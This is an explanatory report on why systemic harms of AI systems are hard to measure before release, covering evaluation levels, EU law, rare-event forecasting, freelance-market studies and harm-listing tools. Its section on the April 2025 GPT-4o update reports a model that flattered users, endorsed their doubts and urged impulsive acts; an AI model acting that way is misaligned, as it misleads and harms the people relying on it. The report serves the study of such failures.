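# Forecasting the systemic harms of AI systems before deployment, and the limits of comparisons with earlier technologies

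## What a systemic harm is and at which level it is measured

A systemic harm of an AI system is a harm that arises in a society, an economy or an institution from the wide use of the system, and not from any single output. For example, it would be a systemic harm if people in some country stopped believing news photographs because so many of the ones they saw came from image generators. Companies and governments have to decide about a system's deployment (its release for real use) when hardly anybody uses it and the harm cannot yet exist. They have to rely on forecasts and on the record of comparable technologies, meaning earlier ones whose known effects serve as a guide to the effects of the new one.

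They lack evidence of direct impact, meaning a measured effect of the system itself. "Direct" describes the evidence, not the length of the causal chain. Suppose a chatbot draws programmers away from public question-and-answer sites, and five years later everyone has worse reference material. That loss counts as a direct impact once researchers have measured it and traced it back to the chatbot. A guess made beforehand from what search engines did to newspapers is not evidence of direct impact, even if it turns out to be exactly right.

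### Three levels of evaluation

Most safety testing examines an AI system by itself, by scoring its responses to prompts or inspecting the data it learned from. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) calls this the capability level and adds two more. At the human interaction level, researchers study people using the system, asking questions such as whether users rely on it too much or whether it works equally well for different groups. The systemic impact level covers the system's effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

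The reasoning comes from safety engineering. Engineers in hazardous industries used to check each component for ways it could fail and judge the whole system by the combined results. This method is inadequate where software and people interact freely, because their interactions can cause harm even when every component works as its designers intended. An AI system in use is a sociotechnical system, which means a technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, adds that these parts evolve together, so the system being tested keeps changing.

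Weidinger and colleagues show how misinformation is measured at all three levels, and the measurements have little in common. At the capability level, researchers check for factual errors by comparing a system's statements with Wikipedia or a database of facts, or by using a test such as TruthfulQA, which measures how often a model repeats falsehoods it picked up by imitating human writing. A system can score badly without misleading anyone, since some false content, such as a generated video of a scuba-diving cat, deceives nobody. A paragraph with a single wrong drug dose might deceive many people.

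The second level needs human participants. Experimenters show them real and synthetic material and test whether they can tell the two apart, or measure whether reading it changes their opinions. Several of the studies that Weidinger and colleagues reviewed found that AI-generated misinformation fooled people more easily than human-made misinformation did. Experiments at this level can also show when a remedy backfires. For example, when a platform labels some items as fake, readers may believe unlabeled items more readily.

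None of this measures public trust, which requires researchers to follow whole populations over time and separate the system's effect from other influences. Weidinger and colleagues hold that foresight exercises can anticipate such harms but that nobody can measure them before deployment, because the effects take time and depend on people adopting the system. Their examples of how to measure these harms come mostly from older media. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2023), for instance, found correlational and causal evidence linking digital media use to low political trust. For generative AI, Weidinger and colleagues cite del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2023), who compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, between places with more and less access to an AI system. That comparison is third-level evidence of a direct impact, and it was possible only because the system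 had already been released.

Evaluators can work on all three levels at once, and a good result at one level does not guarantee a good result at the next. For example, people may check a model's output less when it makes fewer errors. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a workplace case in which researchers observed employees and found that generative AI added work and hidden friction. An organisation going by capability scores alone might have presumed that it would free up employees' time.

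### What makes a harm systemic

Much of what people fear from AI falls into two older categories, accidents and misuse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) defines an accident as a glitch, fault or oversight that makes a system behave in an unexpected and harmful way, and misuse as the deliberate use of a system to do harm. Both usually happen at a particular time and place. In May 2023, an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter, several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly dropped. The effect reached an entire market, but one picture caused it, so it is not a systemic harm in the sense used here. If a thousand such pictures led editors to distrust every photograph of a breaking event, that distrust would be a systemic harm.

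Incident counts can miss harms that have no specific date. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) used more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, to classify how AI harms come about. Hoffmann notes that some harms rarely appear in the database because they do not occur in discrete instances. Examples are the consequences of AI's energy use and what overreliance on AI does to education. The number of recorded incidents is therefore weak evidence about the extent of systemic harm.

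*AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) stresses that systemic effects can arise without any agent acting unethically, and that investigators cannot trace them to individual actions. That seems to describe many cases correctly, but it should not become part of the definition, because some systemic harms are intended. For example, a government might flood the news with synthetic stories so that its citizens stop believing any news.

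A harm is systemic to the extent that the total harm to a system's *n* users, *H(n)*, differs from *n × h* because their uses interact. Here *h* is the harm that one person suffers from using the system when nobody else uses it. The first job applicant with an AI-written cover letter gains from it, so *h* is zero or negative. Once every applicant has one, employers learn nothing from cover letters, and the people who used to write good ones lose a way to stand out. A researcher could test any number of users one at a time and find only benefits.

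Weidinger and colleagues mention harms that blur this line because they are too small to detect in individual interactions but become visible across a whole population. Similarly, a rare side effect of a drug shows up only in data from many patients. But the side effect would exist even if only one patient took the drug, and a large enough trial would detect it before the drug went on sale. A trial that studied applicants separately would not detect the harm from the cover letters, however many applicants it included.

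The related term "structural risk" describes causes, whereas "systemic harm" describes a result. Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the term to the debate in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) because some dangers, such as AI destabilising nuclear deterrence, fitted neither accident nor misuse. Kilian defines structural risks as the dynamics that arise when advanced AI develops and spreads within the wider sociotechnical system, including incentives, unequal power and feedback loops. When competition pushes a firm into releasing an untested model, the cause is structural in Kilian's sense, but the result may be a single failure rather than a systemic harm. Kilian also reports that some researchers regard most AI risks as structural. They may well be right, but the term would then be of little use for sorting harms.

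*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives a narrower definition, covering harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes develop so slowly that there is in principle plenty of time to counteract them. Most systemic harms would fit this definition. It would exclude a government flooding its own news, because that is intentional, and a harm that spreads through an economy in an afternoon, because that is too fast.

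### Two hard cases

A hospital might use a tool that ranks patients for follow-up care and places patients from one ethnic group too low. Each patient passed over suffers a separate individual harm. Hoffmann, who counts bias among AI failures, would class this bias with errors and malfunctions. The tool can also harm the hospital as an institution. Nurses may rely on the ranking and stop forming their own judgement. The neglected patients may stop coming, and so disappear from the data that staff will use to update the tool. The hospital as a whole would then give worse care. This is a systemic harm on a small scale, and correcting the odd ranking would not repair it.

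Weidinger and colleagues also include local settings in the third level. They cite ethnographic work (long-term observation on site) in one police force, where introducing an AI system had amplified unfair discrimination. The third level therefore does not have to be national, so a hospital, for example, can run a closely watched pilot before anyone releases the tool more widely.

The second case is a model on which thousands of firms depend. Suppose any model has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If 1,000 firms each have their own model and these fail independently, about ten firms are down on a typical day and hardly ever more than twenty. If all 1,000 share one model, they all go down together on about one day in 100, and none go down on the other days. An average of ten firms are down per day in both cases, so the individual harms add up to the same total over the years, but an economy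 can cope with ten firms being down and perhaps not with 1,000 at once.

The trigger here is an ordinary accident, but the harm is systemic because its size depends on how many others rely on the same thing. No test of the model can reveal that, because market share is not a property of the model. Sudden outages are the most visible form of this harm, but it can also occur without one. If many employers screen applicants with the same model, a person it misjudges is rejected by all of them. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on AI's systemic environmental risks, describes the same pathway for ecological damage. When developers build their applications on a few foundation models (general models that others adapt), harm can cascade between previously unconnected systems.

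### "Systemic risk" in EU law

Two EU laws use the term "systemic risk" in different senses. In the AI Act of 2024, it means a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable damage to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale to whatever others build on the models. By default, the Act classes a model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but the European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of users.

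The Digital Services Act of 2022 lists systemic risks without defining the term. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess these risks, which include the spread of illegal content and effects on fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors and people's mental well-being. The duty applies whether the risks stem from the design of the service or from the way people use it.

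The AI Act starts from what a model can do, while the Digital Services Act starts from how many people a service reaches. The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act, for example, treats help with biological weapons as a systemic risk. If one person made a pathogen with a model's help, that would be misuse in the terms used above, however many people died. The Digital Services Act is vague, but it comes closer to systemic harm as defined here.

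In Hoffmann's cases, the risk of harm correlated only weakly with the model's capability, which gives some reason to doubt the capability criterion. But this finding concerns discrete incidents, and a database that misses diffuse harms cannot show what predicts them. Both laws also rely on fundamental rights, which fit systemic harm imperfectly. According to one passage that *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) collects from the literature, a societal harm may well affect a particular right without corresponding to it one to one. For example, it is hard to say whose right a general loss of trust in photographs violates.

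### How much evidence exists at the third level

Weidinger and colleagues gathered all the evaluations of ethical and social risks from generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most were at the capability level, and few measured systemic impact. For *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024), Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, largely the same group, then searched the literature systematically up to mid-December 2023. They labelled more than 200 evaluations and found the same gap. Both reviews left out methods that nobody had yet applied to a generative system, and Rauh and colleagues searched only in English. A more important limitation is that ChatGPT had been public for only about a year, so there had been little time for systemic effects to appear and even less for researchers to publish on them.

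On that reasoning, the number should have risen by now. There seems to be no later count using the same method, so the evidence for 2026 is indirect. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers issued with their models, and 248 later sources, for how much detail they gave on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. On a scale from 0 to 3, developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and those by outside evaluators averaged 2.64. Reuel and colleagues deliberately excluded effects on society, so these scores are not direct evidence about the third level.

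Estimating what AI does to the climate requires knowing how much energy the models use. Developers' average score for reporting this fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later, though the earlier group had only four models. One developer told the interviewers that companies leave the subject out to avoid looking bad.

In October 2026, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) still described capability benchmarks as the dominant standard, and called capability a poor proxy for a model's effects on its users. *Real-World AI Evaluation* recommends long field studies and monitoring across many organisations, which would amount to third-level work, but presents them largely as something yet to be built. There are surely more studies of AI's wider effects now than in 2023, but they do not seem to have become a routine part of evaluating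 a system.

Such studies cannot measure the effects of a system that has not been released. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that forecasts or comparable technologies can meanwhile give "initial insights on potential risks of harm". A forecast might, for instance, compare the expected capabilities of AI with the tasks that make up people's jobs. A comparable technology can serve as a proxy for the new one in an estimate, or at least show which mistakes to avoid. Where nothing closely similar exists, they allow looser analogies, such as with the steam engine, as heuristics to be used with caution. They present both methods only as ways to decide where to start looking, and give no track record for either.

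## Why a system's direct impacts often cannot be known before release

The reason why nobody can measure systemic harms in advance fits into four lines:

1. A systemic harm arises only once many people use a system, and usually only after they have used it for a while.
2. Its size depends on how people and institutions adapt to the system.
3. No test before release reproduces wide use, the passage of time or this adaptation.
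4. Therefore nobody can measure a systemic harm before release.

Systemic harm requires wide use by definition. It usually also takes time, but a model that thousands of firms share could fail on its first day of heavy use. As for adaptation, Weidinger and colleagues point out that the effect of false content on public trust depends partly on a society's norms for sharing information and on whether it has fact-checking institutions. The same image generator could therefore do much more harm in one country than in another.

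The argument rests mostly on the premise that tests before release cannot show how society will respond to a system. Testers can watch a few hundred volunteers get used to a chatbot, but they cannot observe how employers, schools, regulators and criminals respond to it, because these groups have no reason to respond to a product that nobody has. Simulating an economy does not solve this problem, because the builders have to write the responses into the simulation themselves, so its results are also a forecast.

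The conclusion is only about measurement, and people can know things they have not measured. Astronomers, for example, know the date of an eclipse decades ahead. The argument does not settle whether anyone can know the social effects of a technology in a comparable way.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British technology scholar David Collingridge made a broader claim in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that in a technology's early stages, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, and that by the time the consequences are apparent, control has become expensive and slow (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

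*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, manufacturers could easily have changed the car's design, but nobody could foresee how it would affect the air or social life. Today the damage is obvious, but change is hard because so much else depends on the car. Collingridge called the difficulty of foreseeing a technology's effects the prediction horn, and the difficulty of changing it once it is established the control horn. The four-line argument above is a narrower version of the prediction horn.

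The car's effects were hard to forecast in 1908 partly because many of the relevant facts did not exist yet. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes early technologies as labile (liable to change), with effects that become evident only as people build them into products, deploy them, scale them up and embed them in social and economic life. Refiners began adding lead to petrol only in the 1920s, so even a thorough test of a 1908 car could not have detected lead in its exhaust.

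### Rare events

Testers can miss a fault simply because they run far fewer conversations than users will. Suppose that a system does something harmful in a proportion *p* of conversations, and that testers run *n* conversations typical of real use. The chance that they see no harmful case is *(1 − p)^n*. If they see none, they can estimate how high *p* might still be by setting *(1 − p)^n* equal to 5%. This gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

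If testers find no faults in 10,000 conversations, the true fault rate could still be 0.03%, because they would miss a fault that common one time in twenty. In a service that handles 100 million conversations a day, that would be 30,000 cases a day. The true rate may well be zero, but the testers cannot tell from this test. To rule out more than one case a day with the same confidence, they would need 300 million conversations without a fault, which is three days of the service's entire traffic.

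A rare fault of this kind is not itself a systemic harm, but it can trigger one, for example when thousands of firms use the same model.

Testers can learn more from the same number of queries by measuring how likely each one is to produce the harmful behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability. A model may refuse a dangerous request nearly every time and still have a one-in-10,000 chance of answering it. An ordinary test would record a refusal, whereas Jones and colleagues record the probability of 0.0001. They obtain it either by repeating the query many times or by computing the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer.

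Jones and colleagues then examine how the highest of these probabilities rise as the number of queries grows. They convert each probability *p* to a score, *ψ = −log(−log p)*. If *S(ψ)* is the share of queries that score above *ψ*, extreme value theory (the mathematics of record highs and lows) implies that for many distributions *log S(ψ)* is close to a straight line, *aψ + b*, for the highest scores. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries than they have run.

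To illustrate the line with invented figures, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% each have at least a 10^−6 chance of producing the behaviour and the single worst has a 10^−4 chance. Going from the worst query in 100 to the worst in 1,000 shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase, to 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore have a chance of about 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, although the highest chance in the test was 0.01%.

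Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting from 900 queries to 90,000. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the predictions were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the top ones.

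The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, even though so many predictions were close. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the ones that missed must have been off by an average factor of at least about 3,000. Most of these misses concerned tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. They would still matter to a developer who wants to know whether a disaster is a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-billion event.

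The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adjust their queries to the model and that users may put it to new uses. They suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small beta test, which helps only as long as people's behaviour stays the same. They also checked their forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in queries, because simulating a full deployment would have cost too much. Going from 10,000 test conversations to 100 million conversations in one day is a ten-thousandfold increase. Even a perfect forecast of this kind would count only bad outputs and would not show what people do with them.

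### Effects between people

Testing more individual conversations would not reveal a harm that arises between users. For example, when every job applicant sends an AI-written cover letter, employers learn less from the letters. Two studies of Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs, have since measured parts of that loss of information.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examined the site's market for coding jobs, where applicants name a price and write a short proposal. The study used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort and the people who made that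 effort were more likely to complete the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for a tailored proposal fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would succeed.

These findings do not show who lost work as a result, so Galdin and Silbert estimated this by building a model of the market from the earlier data and removing the written signal from it. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%. The market's total surplus (the combined gain of workers and employers) fell by only 1%, so most of the effect was on who got the work. These figures are for a simulated market in which proposals carry no information, and nobody has observed them in the real market.

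*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines a tool that Freelancer.com released on 19 April 2023 to workers on its more expensive plans. The tool wrote a tailored cover letter with one click. Access to it raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by 5.2%, although this estimate was not robust. Across the market, the correlation between tailoring and hearing back fell by 52%, and it also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers began to rely more on workers' reputation scores, which probably favours established workers over newcomers.

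An evaluator who had given the tool to a few applicants and counted the replies would have recorded a modest benefit. The market-wide figure is a less reliable measure of the tool's own effect, because it compares one market before and after, without a control market. OpenAI had also released GPT-4, which could write equally good letters, a month earlier. But which of the two products did more to devalue the letters hardly affects what a test on individuals would miss.

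### Responses by others

Much of the tool's effect on Freelancer.com came from the reactions of employers, who did not use it themselves. A similar process may have contributed to some of a series of computer failures in the United States in November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, says that Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. Customers of the bank JPMorgan Chase had trouble with payments on 16 November, and the next day Apple, the hotel chain Marriott and an internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) all had outages.

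Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on security patches. AI had helped uncover widespread flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and an alert in October had set off a rush to fix them. He said some systems did not restart properly after patching. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, relays a report, based on three anonymous sources, that bank executives and the NSA had privately given members of Congress a similar explanation for that week's outages in general. The rush itself is better documented, as Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier.

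Other facts count against a single explanation. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or any connection between the outages. Microsoft traced its failure to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI had not caused it. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that workers at the FAA were replacing old copper wire with fibre-optic cable when a flood of data overwhelmed an older system. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained anything. The link to AI is therefore fairly credible for the NSA, unproven for the banks and unlikely for the FAA.

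If Clayton is right about the NSA, no AI system had to malfunction for the harm to occur. The models would have received top marks on a capability test for finding the flaws. Administrators then rushed to repair the flaws because attackers had similar tools, and some of the repairs broke things. To predict this, evaluators would have had to know how quickly thousands of IT departments can safely install patches, which they could not have learned by studying the model. Even after release, a system's impacts can be hard to identify. The AI systems were in wide use and the outages were visible, but investigators could not readily say which outages AI had helped to cause.

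### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A test that is too short or measures the wrong thing can also miss a change in how a system treats individual users. OpenAI learned this from an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which it released to all users over 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

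Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, including tests of behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of the in-house experts who spent time talking to the model felt that something was slightly off, but they worried mostly about its tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to the experts' unease and released the update.

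Users' ratings may have contributed to both the model's sycophancy and its favourable test results. OpenAI had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI then judged the model partly by the same kind of rating in its A/B test. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A person may well enjoy a flattering answer at first and regret the advice a month later.

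By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Neither of OpenAI's accounts of the episode includes an estimate of how many users acted on the model's responses, so the episode is direct evidence that the model's behaviour changed but provides very little information about the consequences.

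People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and a dedicated test, which the company added afterwards, would probably have caught the problem. Changes in how people use a system are harder to address. OpenAI writes that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year before. Evaluators choose their tests according to how people use a system now, and people may next use it in a way that nobody has thought to test.

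### Pilots and staged release

A developer need not go from no users to 500 million in one step. It can run a pilot with a limited group, or release the system to successively larger groups, as OpenAI did in 2019 with an early text generator called GPT-2. A pilot is already a small release, so the four-line argument still holds, strictly speaking, but it matters much less in practice if the important decision is whether to expand from 1% of users to everyone. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, examines cases as different as drones, Facebook's news feed and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and suggests that society is often trying to prevent harm before a technology is widespread, not before anyone uses it.

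Pilots are good at detecting rare faults. If a service handles 100 million conversations a day, a pilot covering one per cent of them includes a million conversations a day, or 30 million in a month. If no harmful case is found in that month, the upper bound on harmful cases at full scale falls from 30,000 a day to ten. This works only if somebody recognises harmful cases when they occur.

Trials also reveal some failures that arise from the way people work. Andrews cites a computer system for entering doctors' orders that was meant to reduce medical errors. Patient deaths rose significantly after it was introduced, because the system did not perform in practice as people had expected. A trial on a few wards might have exposed the problem if it had been large enough and someone had been counting deaths.

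For effects between people, the choice of group matters more than its size. Suppose a harm occurs only when two users of a system deal with each other. If the developer gives the system to a random 1% of the population, both parties will be users in only 0.01% of encounters, and the harm will be practically invisible. If it gives the system to everyone in one school or town, most encounters there will be between users. Freelancer.com did something like this, largely by accident, when it released its letter-writing tool to a large part of a self-contained market. Workers used it for 17% of all cover letters, and a fall in the letters' value to employers appeared within the first month.

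That is an encouraging result, but some harms would not appear in any pilot, however it was designed. A national examination board will not rewrite its exams for a trial in one town, even if the town changes its own hiring practices. Institutions also have little reason to reorganise themselves around something that may be gone in six months, and such reorganisation often makes a technology hard to remove later. A pilot also cannot speed up slow effects. If reliance on AI makes doctors worse at diagnosis over ten years, a trial would need about ten years to show it, and few developers would wait that long while their competitors were selling.

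OpenAI's A/B test was a small staged release, and it gave a misleading result because it measured users' approval. The company later planned an additional "alpha" phase in which interested users would try some models before launch and comment on them. This should help catch faults that people notice and dislike, but it may do less to catch faults they enjoy. The volunteers are also probably not the people who turn to a chatbot in a crisis. Reversing the update was far easier than withdrawing the car would have been, but OpenAI did it within days only because the fault was visible by then.

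### Evidence from earlier versions

Most AI systems that companies release are new versions of systems already in use, so there is a record of the old version's effects. Croy similarly objects that Collingridge's account of new technologies doesn't explain how to tell whether a technology is new. People in 1990 could predict the effects of electric cars much better than people in 1908 could predict those of cars, because electric cars were not wholly new. Croy therefore rejects the idea that we must either know too little about a technology's effects or learn about them too late. Many technologies, perhaps most, fall between these extremes, and their effects can be forecast with some reliability.

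The record of a system's old version is direct evidence about that version only. Applying it to the new version means comparing two technologies, although unusually similar ones, and is safest when the harm depends on something both versions share. For example, employers lost confidence in cover letters because anyone could now produce a good one with little effort. A better model would not restore that confidence, so evidence from 2023 should also hold for later models.

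Experience with even a close predecessor can mislead forecasters when the new version differs in the respect that matters. The April 2025 update was the latest in a series of changes to a model that had been public for almost a year, and OpenAI had expected it to be fairly subtle. In computer security, better models seem to have changed how everybody around them behaves. When AI found few flaws, IT departments could deal with them at their usual pace, and they would have had little warning from those years of a month with 1,400 fixes.

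Successive versions also make it harder to find out what any one of them did. To separate the effect of GPT-4 from the effect of the tool, Cui and colleagues had to assume that GPT-4's effect had stabilized within a month. With several companies releasing new models every few months, researchers have to make such assumptions more often, and the assumptions become less plausible.

### Forecasting what nobody can measure

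Collingridge would have rejected the eclipse comparison. According to Croy, he held that people decide about new technologies in ignorance, without even a list of the possible outcomes, and that attempts to assign probabilities are bound to fail. Croy replies that this view would undermine Collingridge's own remedy, which is to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Keeping decisions correctable costs money, and nobody can judge how much to spend on it without some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be.

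Croy seems to be right here. Total ignorance would give no more reason for caution than for haste. Collingridge's position may also have been less absolute than the famous quotation suggests. In Genus and Stirling's reading, people may learn how to avoid big mistakes from a class of similar decisions, even when they know little about how a particular technology will work in practice.

The cover letters show what such general knowledge can do. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that an effort can signal ability if it is easier for able people than for others. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, anyone who applied this theory could have predicted that tailored applications would become less valuable as signals, without any data from the new market.

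The two studies differ on the size of the consequences. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, wages fall by 5% and employers fill 1.5% fewer jobs. Cui and colleagues, who had data for the first five months after the tool's launch, found no evidence of a change in wages or total hiring. They call this result preliminary, and the two studies cover partly different kinds of work. The employers in Cui and colleagues' study also still received some informative letters, whereas the simulation assumed there were none.

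## Forecasting harm from what a system can do

In 2022, a forecaster could have used Spence's signaling theory to predict that tailored applications would lose value if most applicants had AI write them, but not to predict whether most applicants would do so. People use "forecast" for both kinds of claim, and also for a list of things that might go wrong.

Take the cover letters again. A list might include the entry "employers may stop trusting applications". It makes no claim about how likely this is, so the only way to fault the list is to name a harm that it omits or an entry that makes no sense. A conditional forecast states what would follow if some condition held. For example, a forecaster might see an 80% chance that employers stop reading cover letters if most applicants use AI. An unconditional probability has to cover the other case as well:

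*P(H) = P(C) × P(H | C) + P(not C) × P(H | not C)*

Here *H* is the harm, *C* is the condition, and *P(H | C)* is the probability of the harm if the condition holds. Suppose the forecaster sees a 60% chance that most applicants will use AI, and a 10% chance that employers will give up on letters even if most applicants don't use it. With *P(H | C)* at 80%, the unconditional probability is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 52%. Someone who knows exactly what the system can do can begin to estimate the 80%, but the 60% depends on prices, habits and competing products.

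### Lists of possible harms

Developers don't usually draw up such lists without being asked. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) reports on ten Google employees who described how they wrote prompts for language models. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI typically thought about harms while writing them. Researchers have built several tools to change this.

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) automates part of the work. The user describes a planned system and picks some problematic behaviours it could show, such as wrongly rejecting people. A language model then lists stakeholders, who for a hiring system might range from the applicant to the applicant's family and society at large. The tool pairs every stakeholder with every behaviour in a table called an ethical matrix and generates a short scenario, or vignette, for each pair. In one vignette, the reader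 is asked to imagine being a qualified applicant whom the system has classified as unqualified, and to complete a sentence about how this might harm them. Paid online workers and the language model GPT-3 both complete the sentence, and the developer reviews the answers.

In trials on five kinds of system, including hiring and disease diagnosis, this produced 4,113 answers, of which Buçinca and colleagues judged only 7% to be meaningless. The workers' answers differed somewhat from GPT-3's. For the hiring system, the workers' answers contained an average of 11.1 kinds of harm per stakeholder and GPT-3's contained 10.9, but together they contained 13.6. Nine professionals who reviewed the results found harms that they believed they would have missed. They also pointed out that people using the tool have to read through a great many harms instead of thinking them up.

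Whether a vignette described a single error or the same error happening repeatedly made no significant difference to the kinds of harm that people or GPT-3 named. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that their wording was too subtle, since in some cases the two versions differed only in saying "a post" or "posts". That may fully explain the result. But systemic harm depends on what happens when many people use a system, so a tool that gives much the same answers for one error as for many is unlikely to find it.

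Farsight runs inside the program a developer uses to write prompts. It converts the prompt into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and compares this with the embeddings of more than 3,000 news reports from the AI Incident Database. The warning on the screen becomes more conspicuous as more reports resemble the prompt. If the developer clicks on it, a sidebar shows the reports, along with a language model's list of possible uses of the product and a harm for each. Another click opens a tree that branches from the product to its uses, then to the people each use affects, and then to the harms they might suffer. The developer can edit every branch.

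Hoffmann noted that diffuse harms rarely appear in that database, so Farsight will tend not to warn about them. For example, a product that gradually weakened its users' skills might not resemble any recorded incident. *RiskLens* (2026) describes another tool, BLIP, which draws on a wider range of sources by collecting the undesirable consequences of digital technologies from online articles.

Wang and colleagues tested Farsight on 42 Google employees in three groups of 14. Everyone first listed, without help, the harms an email summariser might cause. Each group then used a different aid while examining a classifier of toxic text. Finally, everyone listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. The Farsight group named 2.42 more harms on the last task than on the first, and a group with a simpler version of the tool named 3.00 more. The third group, which had a written guide,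 named slightly fewer on the last task than on the first. Farsight users also thought more often about harms that follow from other harms. For instance, one participant saw that a classifier that wrongly rejected job applicants could also undo the company's efforts to hire a more diverse workforce.

It is hard to say whether the longer lists were better. Three raters from a pool of seven scored each harm for likelihood and severity, and the average scores did not change significantly. But the raters barely agreed with one another. Their kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Scores this inconsistent could hardly have shown an improvement or a decline. They also suggest that people experienced in responsible AI cannot reliably rank such harms from one-sentence descriptions, which is a problem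 for developers who want to address the worst harms first.

*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) starts from flaws in how developers build or use a system, such as training data that leave out part of the population. In the first phase, a language model proposes stakeholders, and the researchers choose a few. The second phase produces a vignette for every pairing of a stakeholder with one of five kinds of bias. In the third, people and a language model choose up to two harms per vignette from a fixed list. The last phase collects the most common answers in an ethical matrix and uses statistical tests to identify harms that people chose unusually often for a particular bias.

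For the trial, 251 students judged vignettes about hiring and disease diagnosis. When a diagnostic model was too crude for its task, 80% of the answers for patients included diminished health and well-being. Students mostly expected job applicants to lose opportunities. The expected harms mostly differed only slightly between biases, and only one of eight combinations of setting and stakeholder gave strong evidence that different biases lead people to expect different harms. Tantalaki and colleagues did not compare the students' expectations with what biased systems have actually done. They also left harms to social systems off the list of choices, because such harms are too diffuse to trace to particular design decisions. This omission is sensible given their aim, but it excludes most of what this report calls systemic harm.

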